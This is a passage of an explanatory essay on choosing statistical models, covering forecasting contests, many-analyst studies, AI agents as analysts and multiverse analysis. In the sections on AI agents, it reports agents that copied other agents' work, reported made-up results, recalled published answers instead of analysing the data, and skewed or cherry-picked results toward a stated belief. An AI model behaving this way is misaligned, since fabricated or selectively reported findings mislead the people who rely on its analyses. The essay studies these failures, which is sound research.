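This is a strong argument against ranking methods by a single invented case. It is weaker against a simulation that varies the sample size, noise and correlation and reports where each method fails, as Xu and colleagues did. Readers can then look for the settings closest to their own, but they have to judge which those are, and no grid of settings covers every way the real world may differ from the simulation. For example, all the nonzero effects in Xu and colleagues' study were the same size. Real studies often involve many effects of different sizes, some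 too small to detect, and the advantage of a method that finds "the true variables" is less clear there.

### Forecasting contests

Contests avoid this problem by using real data. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started. In the fourth, M4, entrants had from January to May 2018 to forecast 100,000 time series. These ranged from hourly to yearly and covered topics such as industry, finance and population. Of the 248 participants, 50 submitted forecasts for every series, according to the University of Nicosia, which hosts the contest.

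Unlike the simulations, these contests do not compare AIC with BIC directly. Entrants choose their models however they like, and the contest scores the whole procedure. This is closer to what forecasters do in practice, but it makes it harder to tell which step produced a good result.

No method has won consistently. Simple methods did well in the first three contests, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, while more sophisticated ones gained an edge in M4. The M4 winner was a hybrid of statistical forecasting and machine learning. Its average percentage error was close to 10% lower than that of a benchmark combining standard methods, according to *The M4 Competition* (2018). All six entries that used machine learning alone did worse than this benchmark. Only one of them beat Naïve2, a basic method that adjusts for the seasons and repeats the last value.

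The next contest, M5, reversed this. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, and a student won with LightGBM, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) calls this the first clear win for pure machine learning. The result contradicts some forecasters' claim that complexity always harms accuracy.

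Alroomi and colleagues asked experts why the winner keeps changing. They invited 73 to take a survey, of whom 17 responded, and also interviewed seven. The most common explanation in the survey was the data. The M4 series came from many unrelated sources, while the M5 series all came from one retailer, so a program could learn from thousands of similar products at once. The interviewees cited changes in both the data and the methods, and one thought the methods were the main reason. The sample is small, and the answers are opinions about causes that nobody varied experimentally.

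The M4 contest provides more direct evidence that the type of data matters. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) reran parts of the contest and found that, on the hourly series, simple machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones and came close to the overall winner. Machine learning's poor result over all 100,000 series therefore does not hold for every kind of series.

Even a large contest may not separate the best entries reliably. A contest is like a single round of cross-validation applied to whole forecasting procedures, and the top score is partly luck. One of the experts Alroomi and colleagues interviewed said the top three or four M5 entries were so close that different random starting values could have changed the winner. Another noted that the approach that came fourth in M4 finished 47th of about 5,000 in M5. That is still in the top 1%, so the M4 score was a good guide to which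 methods were strong, though not to their order at the top. M5's 42,840 series were also not independent tests, because anything that affected Walmart's sales as a whole affected thousands of them at once.

### Averaging models instead of choosing one

M4's most consistent finding is that combining forecasts works well. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The second-place entry averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights set by a machine-learning program. The count would be weaker evidence if most of the entries were combinations, but the organizers' benchmark, itself a combination, also beat all the pure machine-learning entries.

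Averaging helps because different models make different mistakes. For two forecasts,

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − ¼ × (difference between the forecasts)².

Suppose one model predicts that a bus will arrive at 12:00, another predicts 12:06, and it arrives at 12:02. The models miss by 2 and 4 minutes, so their squared errors are 4 and 16, with an average of 10. The forecasts differ by 6 minutes, and subtracting a quarter of the squared difference, 9, leaves 1. This is the squared error of the average forecast, 12:03, which misses by one minute. The formula guarantees that the average forecast is at least as good as picking one of the two at random, but not that it beats the better one. Averaging gains nothing if both models miss by the same amount in the same direction.

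The weights can be unequal. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is its probability given the data. Analysts can also turn AIC values into weights by making each weight proportional to e^(−AIC/2). For models A and B, whose AIC values were 306 and 304, the weights are 27% and 73%. The corresponding BIC weights are 83% and 17%. The criteria still disagree, but the disagreement affects how much each model contributes instead of which model the analyst discards.

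In the bus example, averaging the two models with AIC weights can beat the better of the two. It does so when the true average is 18 seconds after noon, because the models are then equally good. Its mean squared error is 0.82, compared with 1 for either model alone and 1.20 for AIC's choice. Averaging also does better than AIC's choice when the true average is noon (0.38 compared with 0.57), but it does worse once the true average is more than a little over 40 seconds after noon. At 54 seconds, its error is 1.48, compared with 1.27 for AIC's choice, because it still gives some weight to a model that is by then plainly wrong.

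This agrees with Yang's conclusion that combining models gives more accurate estimates when selection methods have difficulty choosing. An analyst who wants forecasts and has several models with similar scores therefore has good reason to average them. An average is less useful to the archaeologist who wants to know whether the bones came from one source or two, since a 60% weight on one source and 40% on two expresses uncertainty and does not describe any site. Averaging also requires a list of candidate models and a rule for the weights, so it still depends on assumptions.

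### Predicting from the same source

Contests test only prediction, and only for the kind of data they use. Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, praises M4 but sees differences between it and the forecasting problems that practitioners face. Alroomi and colleagues add that a method may win because it best suits a contest's data, scoring rule and benchmarks. They also want entrants to explain in advance why their method should work, because without a testable explanation nobody can judge where else it will work. In M4, only 17 of the top 50 methods came with information about how they worked.

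Scientists often want a model to hold in situations unlike those that produced the data. Navarro gives an example from research on how people sort objects into categories. Lee and Navarro asked people to rate the similarity of nine items, made by combining three shapes with three colors. The best statistical criterion they knew of selected a representation with four dimensions, two for shape and two for color, and it described the ratings well. They then gave people a sorting task with the same items, and models that used this representation did very badly. People could pay attention to whether an item was a circle, for example, but the representation had no separate dimension for that. Handling both tasks required a representation with six dimensions, one for each shape and each color.

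Held-out similarity ratings would not have revealed the problem, because the four-dimensional representation would have predicted them well too. Navarro doubts that any statistical procedure can estimate how well a model will do in experiments nobody has thought of yet. Psychologists value the Rescorla-Wagner model of learning, published in 1972, more for predicting new effects than for predicting repeats of old experiments. One of these effects is overexpectation, in which the learned responses to two signals that each predict a reward well become weaker when the signals appear together with the same reward.

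## Experiments in which many analysts receive the same data

In a many-analyst study, the organizers give many researchers the same data and question, have them work independently, and compare their results. This measures how much a finding depends on who did the analysis. It doesn't show who is right, because analysts can all agree and still be wrong. Simulations and contests check methods against an answer that somebody knows or will soon know, but most research questions have no such answer.

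Before analysts can use a criterion such as AIC to choose between models, they have to decide which observations to keep, how to measure each concept and which variables to adjust for. A specification is one complete set of these choices.

### Soccer, social policy and finance

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and included card counts for 146,028 player-referee pairs.

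The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Their odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in this direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The teams therefore disagreed mainly about the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. The spread remained even though they had commented on one another's methods before submitting their final results.

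Results were more divided in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022). Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams drew 89 conclusions, as some drew two. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive.

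Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions that the teams had made and tested how much of the variation in results these explained. The decisions accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs for at most 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues concluded that most of the variation is idiosyncratic. But they also simulated 2,304 models whose results should differ only because of the programmed choices, and 23 decisions explained only 16% of the variance. So the low figure for the real teams probably also reflects how hard it is to account for choices whose effects depend on one another.

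*Nonstandard errors* (Menkveld and colleagues, 2024) reports a finance experiment in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses on the same trading data. An ordinary standard error measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample. Menkveld and colleagues coined "nonstandard error" for the uncertainty from the choice of analyst, and measured it by the range that covers the middle half of the teams' estimates. The median team estimated that market efficiency had declined by 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The typical team's standard error was 2.5 points, which by itself would spread the middle half of the estimates over about 3.4 points. The participants underestimated how much their results would differ.

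### One hundred published claims

Organizers of such experiments may pick questions on which they expect disagreement. To learn what is typical, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, stratified to cover the main fields. From each study they selected one claim that the original authors had supported with a statistically significant result. At least five analysts examined each claim with the original data, and 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses in total.

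Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run any analyses they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they produced one statistical result for comparison with a particular result in the original paper, and the organizers sometimes told them which data or measure to use. The conclusions below come from the first task and the effect sizes from the second.

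Aczel and colleagues converted the effect sizes to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, a d of 0.05 is a difference of 3.5 millimeters. Of the 396 effect sizes they could compare, 34% were within 0.05 of the original and 57% were within 0.20. Only five of the 95 studies had every reanalysis within 0.05.

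The median new effect was also smaller, at 0.35 compared with 0.43 for the originals. The original authors may have leaned toward analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts toward ones that gave small effects. The first explanation is plausible because every claim in the sample came with a significant result. If the original authors chose an analysis partly because its result was significant, a fresh analysis will tend to give a smaller effect.

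The conclusions agreed more often than the effect sizes. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. In 24% the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% an effect in the opposite direction. An analyst who found an effect of 0.30 where the original study found 0.43 would still support the original claim.

Yet all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. (Coincidentally, 34% of the effect sizes were also close to the original.) This is compatible with the 74% figure because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. The 133 dissenting reanalyses were spread over 66 claims, or about two for each.

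All five analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 claims, and a majority did for 80. If every analyst had independently had a 74% chance of supporting the original conclusion, all five would have done so for about 22 claims, since 0.74⁵ is 0.22. If the dissent had been concentrated on as few claims as possible, about 73 claims would have had unanimous support. The actual number is closer to the first figure, so some claims were more fragile than others, but the sample did not divide neatly into solid and doubtful claims.

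The type of study made the clearest difference to how closely reanalyses matched the original results. According to Aczel and colleagues, 44% of the effect sizes from reanalyses of experiments were within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% for observational studies. All analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies. This makes sense because random assignment makes the groups comparable and leaves the analyst fewer variables to adjust for. Even for experiments, though, more than half of the effect sizes differed from the original by more than 0.05.

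Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher did not get results closer to the original ones, but most analysts rated themselves highly, so this provides little evidence about beginners. Original conclusions held up somewhat more often in reanalyses that reviewers rated as medium quality than in those they rated as high quality, but the difference may be noise.

Larger samples did not bring more agreement either. Results within 0.05 of the original had almost the same sample sizes as the other results. More data reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce differences between analysts who are estimating different things. Suppose one analyst averages all the bus's arrival times and another leaves out the days when a bridge was closed. If closures keep happening at the same rate, their answers will differ however many days they record.

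The sample probably makes published research look more robust than it is. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose results they could not reproduce with the original method. The analysts also read the original paper first, which may have pulled them toward its approach, though some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts per claim are too few to show the full range of reasonable results. The reviewers judged descriptions of the analyses without checking the code, so some of the disagreement may be due to mistakes.

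### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies take a lot of work when the analysts are human. The finance experiment took an estimated 27 person-years. AI agents that write and run their own code can do a similar exercise in a day.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. Of these agents, 100 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used its Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated the yearly trend in six features of the market. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The researchers kept the agents isolated because, in trial runs, some had found and copied other agents' work.

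| Feature of the market | Median trend (% a year) | Range of the middle half (points) | Most important choice | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realized spread (what dealers earn per trade) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
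| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

For trading volume, almost all the variation in the estimates came from whether agents counted dollars or shares. Agents that counted dollars found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points. But for efficiency, realized spread and volatility, the most important choice explained about a fifth of the variance or less.

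The agents then revised their work after written reviews by other AI agents. Although 42% of the revising agents changed their measure, the spread of results stayed almost the same, because about as many estimates moved away from the median as toward it.

In the last stage, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The spread then fell by 80–99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, and the way agents changed their measure of trading volume is good evidence for that. Of the agents that had measured it in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. By a rough calculation, the number using shares rose from 60 to about 97, and the number using dollars fell from 90 to about 53. If the agents had worked out which measure was better, most of the switches would have gone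 one way.

Menkveld and colleagues found that human teams did converge, with nonstandard errors falling by about 47% over all the rounds of feedback. But no single round produced a significant reduction, and every team saw the five best papers during the process. Some of the human convergence may therefore be imitation too.

Agreement among agents can also come from a shared habit. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 counted shares, and the range for trading volume shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. The OpenAI agents had no better evidence than the others that shares were the right measure. Similarly, all 150 original agents estimated a trend by ordinary regression, and none averaged the changes from one period to the next, whereas 58% of the human finance teams had. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged this.

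### Mistakes

Some of the disagreement between teams comes from errors. When Breznau and colleagues reran each team's code, they found coding mistakes and models that differed from what the team had intended. Some teams changed their results and conclusions after learning of these problems.

AI agents make mistakes as well. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 analyses with four language models, and an AI auditor checked the full record of each. In early runs, some agents reported made-up results, and others recalled the published answer to the soccer question instead of analyzing the data. In the main experiment, the auditor rejected a third of the analyses.

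Even the same language model with the same instructions can give different results. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to combine twelve yearly files on government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick and to estimate how often departments reappoint people. They ran every combination of model and settings ten times, for a total of 480 runs. The results differed mostly because of how the models' programs prepared the data. Some programs mistakenly left out one of the files, but preparing the data also required judgments that the instructions did not cover, such as what to do with a record that doesn't name the department. Most runs found no significant relationship in the final regression, but a few would have led an analyst to report one.

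Mistakes don't explain all of the disagreement. In the finance experiment, results varied less among teams whose work others could reproduce, but they still varied. In the soccer study, analysts' ratings of one another's methods did not account for the differences in results.

### Questions with more than one meaning

Analysts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, and the soccer question allows several. To find out whether players with dark skin get more red cards, an analyst can compare the rates without adjusting for anything. To find out whether referees discriminate, the analyst has to compare players who are alike in other ways, such as position, because some positions involve more fouls.

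The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl criticized the soccer study, arguing that the teams received a vague question and had to infer the estimand themselves. When Auspurg and Brüderl ran hundreds of specifications for the question about discrimination alone, the results varied much less than those of the 29 teams. *Many analyses*, a blog post by tpmorris, discusses this criticism and gives three conditions for comparing analyses to see how sensitive a result is. The analyses must have the same estimand, they must be able to give different answers, and there must be real doubt about which answer to trust if they differ. Many-analyst studies don't always meet the first or third condition.

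In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents disagreed about trading volume because they used different estimands. The number of shares traded fell, but the price per share rose enough to increase the dollar value of trading. Both groups were right about what they measured, so whether volume rose depends on the measure. In the social-policy experiment, teams could measure immigration by the share of immigrants in the population or by the recent change in that share, and 16 teams drew a separate conclusion for each.

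Criteria for choosing between models, such as AIC and cross-validation, compare models of the same outcome, so an analyst can't use them to decide whether to model shares or dollars. They also can't settle whether to adjust for a player's position, because the model that best predicts red cards may not be the right one for the analyst's question.

More precise questions should therefore reduce disagreement, and there is some evidence that they do. In the finance experiment, results varied less on questions that required fewer decisions, such as the trend in a market share, than on the abstract question of market efficiency. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the specification that one human team had used for the soccer data and let them depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's. Aczel and colleagues think that loosely worded claims contributed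 to the disagreement in their study, but they could not test this.

### Disagreement when the question is fixed

Fixing the estimand does not remove all disagreement. Bertran and colleagues specified it in advance for three data sets: the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters. Agents used the voter survey to estimate whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Even among the analyses that passed the audit, some estimates were positive and others negative. The agents had adjusted for different variables and used different regression methods and survey years.

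Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible made only a modest difference. Agents openly encouraged to search for supporting results reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to look for support, compared with a little over a fifth of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it.

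In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief can be enough to change the results that AI agents report. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a view on one of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The study used 20 agents for each side of each question.

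On immigration, the average estimates of agents on the two sides differed by 0.020. The difference was 0.028 among 42 human teams with known views on the issue, so the agents reproduced about 72% of the human gap. However, Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between their teams' prior beliefs and their results, so the evidence about human researchers is mixed.

Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. The correct answer was then zero, but the two sides still differed by 0.008. At least part of the gap therefore came from the agents' choices.

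The full record of each run shows that the two sides had almost the same results after the first round. When a simple model gave a negative effect, an agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them. Both responses are reasonable, but each agent kept looking in the direction that suited its view. The gap between the two sides grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents chose which model to report. The agents in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues did not have to produce a hundred models and pick one, which may be why a stated opinion mattered less there.

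Reviewers found little wrong with the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, with no significant difference between the two sides. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and at least two of the three experts accepted 31. However, the experts often disagreed, and they saw only a summary of each analysis, so they could not have found mistakes in the code. They also could not see the 99 models that the agent had fitted but not reported.

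Miao and colleagues also show that the effects of analysts' choices are more predictable than the social-policy experiment suggested. They collected 4,392 specifications that the agents had tried on the immigration question and that had passed review. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, a machine-learning program could tell from the choices in each which was which 92% of the time. Predicting an estimate's sign is easier than predicting its size, and the agents' choices were recorded in more detail than the human teams'. But the result suggests that much of the variation that Breznau and colleagues could not explain came from combinations of ordinary choices.

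Researchers can guard against selective reporting by publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. Aczel and colleagues expect this to reduce the tendency of original studies to report larger effects than reanalyses, but to do little about the differences between analysts. A plan commits a researcher to one analysis without showing that it is better than the alternatives. The social-policy experiment supports this view. Its teams had to submit their plans before running their models, and their results still ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

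## Robustness as a criterion

Instead of committing to one analysis in advance, a researcher can run every defensible one and see whether the conclusion changes. This is called a multiverse analysis, and one researcher can do it without recruiting dozens of teams. It shows the range of results and which choices they depend on, whereas AIC and BIC are used to select a single model.

### Eight analyses of ten bus arrivals

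The researcher lists the choices and the options for each, removes options that are invalid for the question, and runs every remaining combination. The researcher then examines how much the results vary and which choices cause the variation.

Suppose the bus company introduces a new timetable, and a passenger wants to know whether the bus now runs later. The passenger has noted how many minutes late it was on ten days:

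- Before the change, it was −2, 1 and 3 minutes late on ordinary days, and 6 and 8 minutes late on two days with a bridge closure.
- After the change, it was 5 minutes late on the first day, then −1, 1, 2 and 3.

The passenger can include or exclude the closure days, include or exclude the first day of the new timetable (when drivers were still getting used to it), and compare means or medians. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The table gives the change in lateness in minutes.

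| Closure days | First day of new timetable | Change in mean | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| Keep | Leave out | −1.95 | −1.50 |
| Leave out | Keep | +1.33 | +1.00 |
| Leave out | Leave out | +0.58 | +0.50 |

The sign of the result depends entirely on the choice about closure days. Changing that choice moves the result by 2.3 minutes on average, compared with 0.6 minutes for the choice about the first day and less than 0.1 for the choice between mean and median.

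The average of all eight results, −0.28, suggests a slightly earlier bus but doesn't answer a sensible question. To learn how the new timetable affected the bus, the passenger should leave out the closure days, since the bridge closed only before the change. The four results without those days are all positive. To learn whether the wait at the stop got shorter, the passenger should keep them, and the four results that include them are all negative. Ten days are too few to be confident of either answer, but the analysis does show that the passenger needs a reason for including or excluding the closure days.

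A specification curve shows the same information in a graph. The researcher sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options that produced each one below it. Here, the marks for "keep the closure days" would all be under the lower half of the curve.

### From Leamer to the specification curve

The idea is older than these names. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, the economist Edward Leamer (1983) wrote that econometricians like to present themselves as agricultural experimenters, who assign fertilizer to plots at random and compare the yields. He called this image "grossly misleading". Economists can seldom randomize, so their results may depend on arbitrary choices about the regression.

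Leamer's remedy was extreme bounds analysis. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes it as running the regression with every combination of control variables and calling a relationship robust only if it is significant in all of them. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* objects that the bounds contain no more information than traditional tests for leaving out variables, and that the method is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later argued that Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the solution, according to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*.

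Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the term "multiverse analysis". They reanalyzed a study of 275 women, which had reported that on fertile days single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. Where possible, they took alternative analysis choices from the original researchers' papers, including five ways to define fertile days. These choices made 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. The published analysis had p = 0.012, but only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a significant result. For a second study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations did.

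Steegen et al. also looked for the choices that made the results vary. One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. In the second study, the result for social attitudes was significant in nearly every combination of choices that counted these women as single, and in none that counted them as in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend a clearer question, which would have cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40.

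Simonsohn and colleagues developed the specification curve and added a significance test for the whole set of specifications. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. One of their examples is a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out as outliers, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimate had the predicted sign in 1,704 of them but was significant in only 37.

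They shuffled the names among the storms 500 times to remove any real link between names and deaths, then ran all the specifications on each shuffled data set. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the real data gave no more significant results than we would expect if names had no effect.

### Ten management studies

AI agents have made multiverse analysis much cheaper. Gao and Xiao had agents run multiverse analyses of ten published studies from a leading management journal. The median study cost $56 and took about three hours of agent time. One agent reproduced the published result, and another listed the possible analytical choices. A third rated each choice as valid, questionable or invalid, and decided how to calculate significance before anyone had seen an estimate. Other agents ran the specifications and checked the code.

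Gao and Xiao call the studies A to J to protect the original authors. The table shows how many of the 1,755 estimates had the published sign, and how many were also significant at the 5% level. The last column comes from repeating the whole process with another company's AI model, which made its own list of choices.

| Study | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and significant | Same, with the other AI model |
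|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | – |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | – |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | 0% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
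| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Gao and Xiao define a conclusion as the published sign plus significance, and by that definition no conclusion held in more than 78% of the specifications they validated. The claim in their abstract that some conclusions hold across every validated specification is true only of the sign, in study A and in the main analysis of study F.

For nine of the ten studies, the main result kept its published sign in most specifications, but it was significant in most specifications for only two, D and F. A low share does not prove that a result is false, because the study may have had too little data to detect a real effect under stricter methods. Gao and Xiao chose some of the studies deliberately, so the shares also don't measure how robust the journal's papers are in general.

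In three studies, the agent rated the original authors' own headline choice as invalid:

- Study A adjusted for variables measured after the policy change it was studying, which the policy could have affected. Without them, the median estimate was about half the published one.
- Study C treated neighboring observations as separate evidence, although the treatment applied to whole areas. Treating each area as the unit raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150.
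- Study D relied on a subsample defined by a choice that people made after the treatment.

Five of the ten papers contained a claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that the study's own data contradicted. For example, one stated that calculating standard errors at the level of treatment made no difference, but every headline result lost statistical significance when the agents did so. Readers could not have discovered this from the published tables.

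### When agreement misleads

Specifications can agree because they share a bias. In study J, 91 of the 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, the strongest support after D and F. The agents then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect before the treatment has happened, when there should be none. 90 of the 91 specifications showed an effect. The treated and untreated groups evidently differed from the start, and most of the specifications did not correct for that difference. A design that compared each unit with itself over time did better on the placebo test, and its estimate was close to zero.

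All the specifications also use the same data, so they tend to agree even if there is nothing to find. Simonsohn and colleagues show this with an experiment that sent employers fictitious résumés with distinctively Black names or other names. The résumés with Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90 of their specifications. But this agreement was weak evidence, because when they shuffled the names, all 90 specifications agreed on the sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets. It was stronger evidence that 85 of the 90 results were significant, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 data sets.

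For study A, Gao and Xiao ran a similar test by pretending that the policy had started on each of 172 other dates. The results for the real date were unusual enough to be significant (p = 0.035). With a previously chosen set of dates, they were not significant (p = 0.09 or 0.12, depending on the measure). A third AI model classified this type of test as inadmissible for the study.

### Counting is not weighing

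The share of specifications that support a conclusion also depends on how many versions of each option the researcher lists. Suppose the passenger adds a third option, leaving out any day when the bus was more than five minutes late. This removes the same two closure days as before, so it gives the same results. Now 8 of 12 specifications show a later bus instead of 4 of 8, although the passenger has learned nothing new. The rule against redundant specifications excludes exact copies like this one, but researchers have to judge when two similar options are different enough to count separately.

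Poor specifications can make a sound result look less robust. Suppose ten good specifications all find a significant effect, and the researcher adds ten more that use a much noisier measure. If none of the new ones finds a significant effect, the share that do falls from 100% to 50%, but the evidence from the good measure is as strong as before.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes disputes of this kind. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three large data sets with specification curves and concluded that the association between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues rejected some of their choices, ran a specification curve on the same data for social media use among girls, and found a substantial negative association. Both results can be right, because an average over all teenagers and all technology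 can hide a larger association in one group.

In political science, Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas reported that results varied widely across models. Auspurg, one of the critics of the soccer study, replied that many of their models made no sense once the research question was stated precisely, and that those models produced much of the variation.

Rohrer and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of probability", the assumption that the most common result is the most likely to be correct. In study B, only 22 of 243 specifications supported the conclusion. But a different research design, which compared units just above and just below a cutoff for receiving the treatment, supported it consistently. Gao and Xiao left this evidence out of the percentage of supporting specifications, but found it more persuasive than the other specifications.

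### Every list leaves something out

Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. Without a theory to identify the possible choices, a list of them depends on what its author happened to think of.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, measured how much such lists miss. They used language models to extract decisions from the code of 223 analyses of the soccer data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, and found 317 decision points with 777 options. The AI analyses came from the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, who had sorted the decisions into fixed categories. About a third of the 1,120 decisions Bertran's team recorded fit no category. Balaji and colleagues also compared the decision points they extracted with a codebook of eleven from the same experiment, and 60% of the most common ones were missing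 from it. More than half of the analyses involved some of the missing decision points.

The figure of 317 is probably too high, because Balaji and colleagues kept decisions separate when in doubt, and repeating the grouping step on identical input gave between 281 and 317. Only 17 decision points came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided the analysts. A statistical model using these 17 could predict about 26% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, nearly as much as the 29% it could predict using 36 decision points. Even 17 decisions with two options each make 131,072 specifications. These findings all come from one data set.

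An AI model's omissions can change how robust a result appears. In study I, the treated group was already on a different trend before the treatment. The first AI model adjusted for this in every specification, and 10% of its specifications supported the published result. The second never listed that adjustment, and its share was 46%. In every such case that Gao and Xiao observed, the omission made the published result look more robust. They recommend combining lists from several AI models.

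Completing the list would not resolve every difference between the two models. In studies A, D and H, they differed mainly in how they calculated significance. In study H, the first model used a test based on the study's random assignment, and no specification passed it. The second used a different test, and 38% of specifications passed.

### What defenders reply

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no list of specifications is complete and that different experts will draw up different ones. They think removing judgment is neither possible nor desirable. But they argue that reporting only a few specifications is worse. A typical paper reports between one and twenty, and an author can more easily pick a few favorable results unnoticed than manipulate a whole family of analyses. Researchers can also commit to a specification curve in advance, as they can to a single analysis.

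They also argue that the method helps identify the source of a disagreement. Two researchers who accept the same specifications as valid, but report different ones, would publish nearly the same curve. If their curves differ, the dispute is about theory or statistical validity, and more analysis of the same data won't resolve it. In the hurricane debate, the critics and the original authors disagreed about which analyses were valid, but readers didn't have to take sides, because changing almost any arbitrary decision in the original analysis made its result nonsignificant.

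Steegen et al. also concede that a multiverse analysis is subjective, but they consider a single result based on arbitrary choices much more misleading. They did not intend the analysis to produce one number for the strength of the evidence, although they suggest averaging the p-values as a possible first step.

Andrew Gelman co-wrote both that paper and the later one with Rohrer and Hullman, which recommends using the method mainly for reflection and criticism. This answers much of the objection about incomplete lists, because a critic needs only one reasonable alternative with a different answer to show that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. Showing that a conclusion is robust requires checking all the reasonable alternatives and ruling out a bias that they share. Disagreement among valid specifications is therefore more informative than agreement. But critics also have to justify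 their alternatives, because a bad one can make a sound result look fragile.

Running the combinations is mechanical, but researchers must judge which options are valid, so a multiverse analysis needs more than the data.

### Outliers and new settings

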